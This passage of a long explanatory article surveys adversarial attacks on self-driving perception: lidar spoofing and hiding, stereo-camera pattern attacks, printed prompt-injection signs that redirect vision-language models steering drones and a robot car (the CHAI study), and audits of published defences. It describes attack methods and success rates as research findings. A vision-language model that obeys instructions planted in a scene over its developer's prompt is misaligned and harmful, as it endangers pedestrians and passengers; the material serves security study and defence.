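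The change of hardware did less to stop hiding attacks. Sato and colleagues found that a rapid stream of pulses, not timed to match the lidar's, replaced real points with random noise. In a physical test, five parked cars disappeared from Apollo's lidar detections for over ten seconds. The researchers then simulated the effect on a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. With three lidar models, including one with random timing, the car crashed in all ten runs if the attack began at least 18 metres away. With a fingerprinting lidar, it did not crash in any of 70 runs across seven starting distances.

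In 2025 the same group, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, reported a way around the fingerprinting in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Their revised attack used some knowledge of the lidar's scanning schedule. On the unit that had prevented every simulated crash, it removed 96% of the points within the targeted area, compared with at most about 20% for the earlier method. The detector missed a real car 12 metres away 98% of the time over 15 seconds. The researchers did not repeat the crash simulation, so they showed that the attack works against the sensor and detector but did not directly test whether it would make the whole car crash.

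### Attacks on moving vehicles

Hitting a moving lidar is harder because the false signal has to follow the vehicle's motion, according to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of lidar attacks. For the 2025 study, Sato and colleagues built a roadside device that could track a lidar from 110 metres away. A person drove a lidar-equipped car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, and the researchers measured how often software failed to detect the pedestrian. The table gives these failure rates, with the attack figures for 60 km/h.

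| Distance to pedestrian | Lidar without fingerprinting: attack | No attack | Lidar with fingerprinting: attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |

For the lidar without fingerprinting, the attack clearly worked down to 20 metres, which the researchers give as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The result for the lidar with fingerprinting is much weaker. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack. The researchers attribute the decline in the attack's success at short range mainly to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's signal, but the attack's real effect is hard to judge when the software missed the pedestrian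 so often without it.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small self-driving development vehicle that had an older lidar and was controlled by Autoware. At 5 km/h it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car in normal conditions but drove into the car under attack. At 15 km/h an attack made it stop for a wall that did not exist. These tests show that false lidar data can change what a real vehicle does. However, the vehicle detected obstacles with lidar alone, and grouped nearby points by distance instead of using a neural network, so the tests provide little evidence about fusion or about adversarial examples in the narrower sense. The researchers called fusion with other kinds of sensor "far from being sufficient as a defense", but their driving test had no camera check, so it does not support that claim.

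A hiding attack of this kind also leaves random noise in the lidar data, and Sato and colleagues think that software could easily recognise it and slow the car down. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes recovering the scene as difficult, because the individual false points look like real ones and the noise preserves almost nothing of the original shapes. The paper proposes working from the lidar's full light signal instead. A car may therefore detect that something is wrong without knowing what is ahead. Slowing down would prevent many collisions, but it would still let an attacker disrupt traffic.

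*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference instead of a laser to manipulate lidar output. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reported the first real-world attack on a lidar-equipped robot's estimate of its own position over a long journey. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to cities and indoor spaces, where earlier ones often failed because there are so many real features to match. It also found that inertial sensors, which measure the robot's own movement, could reveal the attack and limit the error. A laser aimed at the lidar does not alter those measurements, so the inertial sensors provided the independent check that the redundancy argument depends on.

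### Two cameras and one pattern

Stereo cameras show how two sensors can share a weakness. The system finds the same detail in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted. The distance is

distance = focal length × gap between cameras ÷ shift

If two cameras have a focal length of 1,000 pixels and are half a metre apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 50 pixels between their images. If the object's surface has a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, a shift of 60 or 40 pixels matches almost as well, and choosing one of those would put the object at 8.3 or 12.5 metres.

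The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this effect on several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The autonomous vehicle's perception system placed part of it too close, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team ran tests in simulation and with a real vehicle at a test site, and developed software changes that handle repeated patterns differently. The September announcement gives no success rates and does not identify the vehicle's driving system. Rampazzi stressed that fences and other ordinary objects can cause the same error, which makes it a safety problem even without an attacker.

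*DepthVanish* (2025) suggests that repeating a pattern is not always enough to fool stereo depth estimation. A patch with a simple repeated pattern, placed 7 metres away, was estimated to be at 7.1 metres. The attack had almost no effect until the researchers optimised the spacing. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched for effective patterns using only a model's output, and the patterns also worked on other stereo models. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an object with a texture that made it blend into the background, which caused a full perception system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

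Lidar should be a good check on these errors because it measures distance by timing reflected light rather than by matching patterns between images. But a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports a close obstacle would still brake for the cameras' false reading.

### What the second sensor costs an attacker

Adding lidar stops attackers from hiding an obstacle by changing only its colours, which is the cheapest method. They must instead build an object that fools both sensors or attack the lidar separately. Designing the object requires knowledge of both the camera and lidar models, and the 2021 team said printing its one-metre cone at full size would take an industrial printer. The moving-vehicle attack needed costly roadside tracking equipment and a clear view of the lidar.

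Neither attack is necessarily easier for people to notice. In a survey of 105 people, the altered cone seemed as innocent as an ordinary one. People can't see infrared laser light, though they can see the equipment that produces it. A second sensor is therefore more likely to make an attack harder to carry out than to make it easier to notice.

How well a robotaxi is protected depends on details that companies keep private, such as how its software resolves disagreements between sensors. None of these studies tested a robotaxi in service. Researchers attacked open-source releases of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, mostly in simulation. Sato and colleagues could not include Waymo's lidars in their 2023 comparison because Waymo does not sell them. Before publishing their 2025 study, they informed several companies that develop automated vehicles with lidar. They also acknowledged that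 robotaxis such as Waymo's may have their own countermeasures. Without public tests, outsiders can't tell whether those countermeasures would stop a laser attack or an object shaped to fool both sensors.

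## Printed instructions aimed at vision-language models

The attacks described so far make a car's software misperceive the scene. Some newer cars and drones also use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. An attacker can try to influence such a model by putting written instructions in front of its camera. The model may correctly identify pedestrians and a crossing but still choose a dangerous action because it follows the instructions on a sign.

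### Why words in a scene can act as instructions

A vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder converts a picture into lists of numbers, a tokenizer converts written text into lists of the same kind, and a language model combines them to produce an answer:

answer = L(V(image), T(prompt))

Here V is the image encoder, T the tokenizer and L the language model. The prompt is the developer's text, such as a question about what the car should do next. Developers hope these models' general knowledge will help in situations that are rare in driving data, such as a worker directing traffic with a handwritten sign.

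The stop sign detectors of 2017 could only output boxes, labels and confidence scores. The appearance of a poster reading "proceed" might have changed a label, but its meaning could have no effect. In a vision-language model, the words on the poster and the developer's prompt reach the same language model, and nothing reliably marks which of them it should follow. Chatbots have a similar weakness, called prompt injection, when they process a web page or email containing hidden commands. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, OpenAI has acknowledged that developers can probably never rule out prompt injection completely.

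### The CHAI experiments

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University tested this weakness on machines that move. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, which they presented at a security conference in 2026, set three tasks:

- **Emergency landing:** a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
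- **Driving:** a model receives six camera views from a car and chooses an action, such as braking. The attacker's sign calls for a different, unsafe action.
- **Tracking:** a drone searches for a police car, and the attacker puts misleading text on a civilian car.

The researchers tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The attacker knew the task and the developer's prompt and could send the model trial images, but had no access to the model's internals. Another language model suggested short commands, and a search program looked for the wording and appearance that worked on the most images. In one scene, a word that failed in one set of colours worked in another.

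The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, first without the sign and then with it.

| Task and model | Images used to choose the sign | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% → 72.8% | 0% → 71.4% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% → 66.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% → 81.8% | 2.1% → 81.9% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% → 54.7% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% → 92.0% | 0% → 91.0% |
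| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% → 92.5% | 15.0% → 66.5% |

These figures differ slightly from those in most news coverage. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) gives success rates of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The revised paper's text still gives 95.5%, but its results table has no tracking rate above 92.5%, and the conference slides by Burbano and colleagues give a maximum of 92%. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

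The rates without a sign matter more. On new driving images, GPT-4o almost never gave the attacker's answer without a sign, but gave it four times out of five with one. InternVL gave that answer a third of the time even without a sign, so a car that relied on it would be dangerous without any attacker. The sign raised InternVL's rate by only 18 percentage points, and the reported spread on both rates is about 15 points either way, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

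The results on new images show that one sign can work in scenes the attacker did not plan for. Signs chosen to work across many images succeeded 71% of the time on new ones. Burbano and colleagues also chose signs for individual landing images, and these worked 84% of the time on the images they were made for but only 48% of the time on new ones. Researchers attacking stop signs had also found that optimising over many views helped. But the new images were tested on the same model, so these results don't show that a sign chosen on GPT-4o would work on a different one.

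In the driving test, the researchers digitally edited signs into real street photographs and recorded the model's answers, which did not control a car. The 81.8% is therefore a component-level rate. For the landing task, they also ran a closed-loop simulation, where the attack succeeded at the system level. The drone landed on the safe roof in every run without the sign and on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with it.

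### The robot car

Burbano and colleagues ran a physical test with a small robot car in a university corridor. A vision-language model used images from the car's camera to issue commands such as "continue" or "stop". The researchers printed the signs and placed them on or near another robot vehicle.

| Model | No sign | Sign on another vehicle | Sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
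| InternVL | 17.4% | 54.3% | 42.1% |

In one example, GPT-4o wrote that the car might hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe and told the car to proceed. Because the model had already identified the danger, a more accurate camera or detector would not have prevented this error.

In the runs without a sign, the researchers also removed the object that carried it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the words. A blank sign would have been a better control. Still, an extra vehicle in the corridor should make a model less likely to drive on, so its presence is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The test shows that the attack can survive printing, camera distortion and changes in light, but it provides little evidence about a full-size car approaching a sign at speed, where the words would be legible only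 briefly.

### Why a better reader can be easier to attack

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but the signs affected it more in both the driving and robot car tests. Burbano and colleagues attribute its vulnerability on new images to its better text recognition, which let it read signs even when their appearance was not ideal for the scene.

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) tested text embedded in images on four vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude, with twelve font sizes and ten kinds of visual change. The results suggest that an attack's success depends not only on whether the model can read the text but also on whether its safety training makes it refuse to comply. A newer model may improve at both reading and refusing, which have opposite effects on the attack, so the model's general ability does not show whether the attack might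 work better or stop working altogether.

Burbano and colleagues also tried a conventional adversarial patch, a coloured pattern without words, on the landing task. They used a third model, LLaVA, with full access to its internals. A patch that covered 5.5% of the image worked 10% of the time, and an impractically large one that covered 64% worked 40% of the time. They suggest that the model's step-by-step reasoning made it harder to fool with a pattern. They didn't test printed commands on LLaVA, so the results for the two kinds of attack are only loosely comparable. Still, a developer who had tested only patches of a practical size might have concluded that such a system was fairly robust, and missed the attack that used plain words.

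### The objection about production cars

The study did not show that any production car was vulnerable, and its models were not trained specifically to drive. The driving task took its questions from a research system called DriveLM but used GPT-4o and InternVL to answer them. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, quotes a source at a self-driving company who said that no vision-language model had yet been the sole controller of a production car. Mobileye told Ismail that the attack would matter only for a system that relied entirely on one such model, whereas its own system combines several models with safety rules.

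Mobileye's safeguards would help more against some signs than others. The company describes a majority vote between camera, radar and lidar for braking decisions. If a sign directed the car at a pedestrian, radar and lidar could still detect the person. If a sign directed it down the wrong street, they could not catch the error, because neither can read the sign. Mobileye's system also uses data from other vehicles, so it can give less weight to a new sign that other drivers have ignored. That should help on busy roads, but newness alone doesn't mean a sign is fake, since genuine roadworks signs are also new when they first appear.

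Burbano and colleagues reply that they chose off-the-shelf models because several commercial controllers let people fly drones with such models. This answers the objection well for drones but not for cars, because experiments with general-purpose models driving cars were still crude in late 2026. *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo* (Walford, 2026) describes three researchers who had leading language models drive a rented Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park, where it moved in short lurches.

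Alvaro Cardenas, who co-led the study, told UC Santa Cruz that vision-language models would probably play a major role in future robots and vehicles, and that researchers should find the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. The researchers also argue that the obvious fixes would defeat the purpose of using these models. A filter that removed all text would also remove road signs. A home speaker can be limited to commands from known people, but a car on a public street may need to obey a stranger directing traffic around a crash. The researchers conclude that the machine must judge whether an instruction is appropriate in context, which is much harder than checking where it came from.

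### Which vehicles used these models by late 2026

Waymo's robotaxis are the clearest case. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a slower "Driving VLM" for rare and complex scenes. Waymo trained the Driving VLM using Google's Gemini and fine-tuned it on its own driving data. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show both components feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions, and Waymo (2026) still described this division in August. *Waymo AI*, bengravell's personal summary of the 2025 account, adds that the cars run smaller models trained to imitate the large ones, and that a separate safety check examines the driving model's output.

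Waymo's system therefore fits the anonymous source's statement, since the vision-language model is not in sole control. But the statement is narrower than it may sound, because such a model can still influence driving. The Gemini assistant that talks to Waymo passengers is a separate system. It can pass on a request to pull over, but Gangwar (2026) reports in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* that it cannot control the car's movement or route.

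Other companies' claims are harder to interpret:

- **DeepRoute.ai**, a Chinese supplier, promotes a vision-language-action model, which outputs driving actions as well as text. *DeepRoute.ai Presents 40B Vision-Language-Action Foundation Model at NVIDIA GTC 2026* (2026) puts the company's driving systems in more than 250,000 production vehicles, but does not claim that all of them run this model.
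- **Mercedes-Benz** was due to be the first carmaker to use Nvidia's vision-language-action model, Alpamayo, in its CLA, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The car offers driver assistance, not driverless operation. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Mercedes planned to open its MB.Drive Assist Pro system to early users in California in December 2026. NVIDIA presents the latest Alpamayo mainly as a development tool from which companies can train smaller models, so a car built with its help may not run Alpamayo itself.
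- **Tesla, Wayve and Waabi** are developing end-to-end networks, which turn sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The companies say these systems can reason like people, but an end-to-end network need not contain a language model. Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems did not meet its safety standard.

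None of the experiments described here tested a printed command on any of these companies' vehicles.

### Attacks on end-to-end driving models in 2026

Researchers also attacked end-to-end models with patterns instead of words. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues, including several of the CHAI researchers, tried to divert a car to a destination the attacker chose without making it crash. The attacker drives ahead of the victim in a vehicle with a screen on the back. A rear camera records how the victim responds, and software changes the displayed pattern to correct the victim's course.

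In simulation, the attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes. It had high success rates against both a vision-language-action model and an older kind of network, and the researchers also tested it on a small physical car. But the simulated victims relied mainly on cameras, and the attacker had to stay in front of them. A passenger who knew the way might also notice the wrong route. Even so, the result is a reason not to conclude from the weak patches in the CHAI study that language-based models resist patterns in general. Sun and colleagues attacked a different model and could adjust the pattern as the victim moved.

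*ReasonBreak* (2026) compared two versions of Alpamayo in closed-loop simulation. Attacks on the planned path succeeded 72% of the time on Alpamayo 1 and 48% on Alpamayo 1.5. The success rate of attacks on the model's stated reasoning also fell, from 48–62% to 40–44%. But attempts to slow the model down worked more often on the newer version. The paper suggests that additional training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, may have improved one kind of robustness while weakening another.

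Slowing a model down can be dangerous even if its final answer is right. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during each extra second its model takes to decide. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, a failure that would not show up in tests that only check whether answers are correct.

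In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) tested only digital attacks. They had full access to three older end-to-end models and added faint changes to recorded driving videos. With the same method, the average steering error ranged from 3.5 degrees on one model to 29 degrees on another, so results on one network were a poor guide to results on the next. The test was open-loop, so it does not show where a car would have gone.

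A new training method can also weaken an old attack. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used vision-language models to help train ordinary sign classifiers, then tested them on a real speed limit sign with printed patches made by the 2017 sticker method. Four classifiers trained this way gave 12 correct answers out of 16, compared with 6 out of 16 for the same four designs with standard training. The 16 answers came from only four photographs, and the researchers had not adapted the patches to the new classifiers, so the improvement might not hold against a more determined attacker.

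### Why a negative result does not carry over to the next design

Suppose a carmaker had shown its 2023 sign detector a poster reading "proceed" and correctly found no effect, only because the detector could not understand the instruction. If the company then added a vision-language model, the old test would provide no evidence about the new car, even with the same camera and poster. The 28 failed combinations in the tests on four commercial cars have the same limitation, since those attacks used patterns designed for detectors.

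Smaller changes can matter too. A failed slowdown attack on Alpamayo 1 would have given false reassurance about Alpamayo 1.5. A negative result applies only to the design and the kinds of attack that researchers tested. To make the same claim about a successor, they would have to repeat the old attacks and add new ones that target its new capabilities.

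## How published defences held up against later attacks

Researchers who propose a defence against adversarial examples usually report that they attacked their own system and failed. Others can check this much more easily than a failed attack on a car, because they can often obtain or rebuild the model and attack it again. They have retested dozens of defences since 2017, mostly by editing image files with full knowledge of the model. The retests are weak evidence about physical attacks, such as using stickers to fool a car, but they show how often a defence that survived its designers' attacks fails when someone tries harder.

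### Image transformations

In *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) tested whether adversarial examples would still fool a network after being scanned or photographed. They took 10,000 handwritten digits, altered with the fast gradient sign method so that a small network misread every one. They then made slight changes like those a scanner introduces, also tried some routine processing steps, and counted how many digits the network now read correctly.

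| Change to the altered digits | Read correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Added noise | 28% |
| Slight blur | 59% |
| Shift by one pixel | 65% |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 78% |
| All four of these together | 80% |
| Combined prediction from five crops | 91% |
| Conversion to black and white | 99% |

They concluded that for reading text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". They were more tentative about cars, but noted that a camera sees a sign many times. They estimated that if the software reads each frame correctly 90% of the time, independently, the chance of it getting half of 30 frames wrong is about one in a million, though their formula gives about one in six million. But frames of the same sign are not independent, and a good attack fools the software on far more than 10% of frames, as ShapeShifter did with stop signs in 2018.

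The changes to the digits were also about the smallest that could have worked, because the attack increased each one only until the network's answer flipped. This left each digit just past the boundary between two labels, where a small disturbance could easily push it back.

An attacker who expects a defence to transform the input can plan for it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a defence that blurs the image, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. Blurring undid 80% of adversarial examples that had barely crossed the decision boundary. But the blur can be treated as the network's first layer, so they attacked the two together and succeeded with changes no larger than before.

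Defences that randomly transform images also failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined one that resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero using expectation over transformation, the method used to make printed patterns work from different viewpoints. They also defeated a set of five transformations that included cropping and JPEG compression. The best of these had kept accuracy above 60%, but they reduced that to zero as well.

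The 99% figure for black-and-white conversion may be more reliable. The digits were already almost pure black and white, so a small change rarely moves a pixel across the threshold. This isn't true of photographs of road signs.

### Three audits of published defences

In the 2017 and 2018 studies, researchers collected recent defences and designed an attack for each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They also estimated how many defence papers from each period had included an adaptive attack.

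| Audit | Methods | Result | Papers of the time with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detection methods | All evaded: five gave no protection, three a little, two some on simple images only | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defences | Six defeated completely, one partly, two held | One third |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences | All circumvented | Nearly all |

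Only two of these 32 methods kept the robustness that their inventors had reported, and both were forms of adversarial training. The auditors did not choose easy targets after seeing the results, and the 2018 audit covered every defence at one leading conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. However, Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas, so the counts are not a failure rate for defences in general.

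The detection methods were designed to flag adversarial examples rather than label them correctly. For one method, the developers added an "adversarial" label to the network and trained it to apply that label to altered images. The network caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then took the extra label into account in their attack and succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed to fool the undefended network.

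Another detector nearly withstood attack. It ran the network 30 times with different parts randomly switched off and flagged any image on which the runs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of their images. They traced the failure to the function they were optimising, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have honestly reported a misleading negative result, despite their expertise and full knowledge of the system. On colour photographs, the successful attack needed changes about five times as large, though still too small to see. They considered this detector the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken.

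*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks showing that combinations of weak defences were not significantly stronger than the individual defences.

### Masked gradients

Most of the failures in the 2018 audit came from gradient masking, in which a defence makes the attacker's gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the model. The attack then fails to find those inputs, and the tester records high accuracy, as they would for a robust model. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences relied on this effect, which some designers had introduced without realising it.

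Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so the calculated gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image. But a slightly larger change flips a digit, and enough flipped digits across the image can still change the label.

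Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's answer, but replaced the staircase with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The ramp's gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough over many steps. For the encoding alone, accuracy under attack fell from the 50% its inventors had reported to zero. For a version that combined the encoding with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone.

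Randomness can also hide the gradient, because the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The gradient can also shrink towards zero or become extremely large in a very long chain of calculations.

Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that even rounding can weaken an attack that relies on gradients. With two labels and the usual loss function, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. If the model's scores for the correct and incorrect labels are 200 and 0, then 1 − p is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer working at ordinary precision stores as zero. If the attacker divides both scores by 100, p is about 0.88 and the factor is 0.12. This doesn't change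 the model's decision on any image, but it gives the attacker a usable gradient. On one published model, Croce and Hein found that the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and that rescaling the scores made the same attack much more effective.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has failed for this reason:

- An attack that takes one step works better than one that takes many.
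- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even with unlimited changes to the image, although anyone could then replace the whole picture.

In the thermometer paper, the white-box attack left the combined defence with 80% accuracy, but adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one without it, so the white-box attack could not have been working properly.

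### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences had learned to design attacks against them. Tramèr and colleagues still got around all 13 defences they tested, using only well-known techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and often concentrated on the one or two components that mattered. One common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it for the new one.

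"Circumvented" here means that accuracy fell well below the original claim, though not always to zero. But most of the defences added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors before publishing, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

Croce and Hein tested defences more uniformly by combining four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no adjustment for each model. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, because a fixed package can miss weaknesses that an attack adapted to the defence would find. One defence in the 2020 audit keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network, which makes its output jump unpredictably. It retained 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack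 but only 7.4% after more persistent runs of two of the same attacks, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another version to 0.16%. They concluded, before there were AI agents capable of research, that nobody could automate adaptive attacks.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up much better. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set the model's parameters θ to solve

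minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of the largest J(θ, x + δ, y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

For each batch of training images, the developer runs a multi-step attack on the current model, then adjusts the parameters so that the model labels the altered images correctly. The developer repeats this throughout training, so the attack keeps adapting to the model. This method directly reduces an estimate of the adversarial risk, whereas ordinary training reduces only the ordinary risk.

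The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When Madry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step fast gradient sign method and large changes to the images, it learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to a multi-step one. They also tested the multi-step attack by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts ended at similar loss values, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the attack was finding nearly the worst case.

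They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. Their model labelled 87.3% of ordinary images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. The attacks in the 2018 audit did not undermine this result. RobustBench now lists the model's accuracy under attack as 44.0%, so years of stronger attacks have lowered it by about two percentage points.

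Later models start from a higher level of robustness. The table gives the best results on three image datasets, from RobustBench as of April 2026 and from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Images and largest change per pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), 8 levels | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories), 4 levels | 78.8% | 62.1% |

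Changes of about 3% of the brightness range make even the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify one image in five. Progress seems to have slowed, since the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

The 62.1% figure for ImageNet may be too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone. The model uses MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a network after adversarial training. When its inventors added it to the leading CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.7% to 75.3%, the figure Bunzel reports. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the model without it. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.8% to 42.3%.

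Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on normal inputs. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with standard ones, and on ImageNet the robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than standard models of the same design. A car using a robust model would therefore make more mistakes in normal driving, even if nobody ever attacked it.

The protection is also narrow, because the model learns to resist the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test of 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when scored by the worst case across all attacks and strengths.

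### Certified robustness

Accuracy measured under attack gives an upper limit on a model's robustness, and a proof gives a lower limit. RobustBench includes one small CIFAR-10 network with both. It provably withstands every permitted change on at least 32.2% of images, and an attack reduces its accuracy to 32.6%, so no future attack of that kind can lower the result by more than 0.4 points. But the network labels only 44.7% of ordinary images correctly.

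Proofs of this sort were long impractical for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that applies to any classifier, whatever its size. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label. That label cannot change as long as the attacker's change to the image is smaller than

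R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

- **R** is the certified radius. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.
- **σ** is the standard deviation of the noise, on the same scale.
- **p_A** is the probability that the classifier gives the most common label to a noisy copy, or a safe underestimate of it.
- **p_B** is the probability of the runner-up label, or a safe overestimate.
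- **Φ⁻¹** is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "stop sign" and 10% "speed limit". Then

R = (0.5/2) × (1.28 − (−1.28)) = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The guarantee works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Cohen and colleagues worked out that, among classifiers that label 90% of the original copies "stop sign", the one most affected by such a shift has a straight boundary perpendicular to it. A change of size 0.3 moves the cloud 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations towards that boundary. The share of copies this classifier labels "stop sign" then falls to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%, which is still a majority. For a change of size 0.64 the share falls to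 50%, and the guarantee ends. Every other classifier with the same original vote keeps at least as large a share, so the guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses.

In practice, developers estimate the probabilities by sampling noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a very high chosen probability instead of complete certainty. It also promises only that the label will stay the same, not that it is right. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted the ImageNet photographs that their classifiers labelled correctly and with a large enough radius:

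| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise. These radii are small in physical terms. A change of size 0.64 can alter one pixel by 163 brightness levels, or 100 pixels by 16 levels each. *LipShiFT* (2025), which presents another kind of certifiably robust network, reports attacks of an even smaller size, 0.14.

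Most stickers fall far outside the radius. Suppose a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels in the camera image and changes each by half the brightness range. Counting one value per pixel, its size is 0.5 × √400 = 10, more than 15 times R. To stay within 0.64, it could change each pixel by only about 8 brightness levels, so it would have to be almost the same colour as the sign. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than R, which may or may not fool the model. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of smoothing that certify regions of other shapes.

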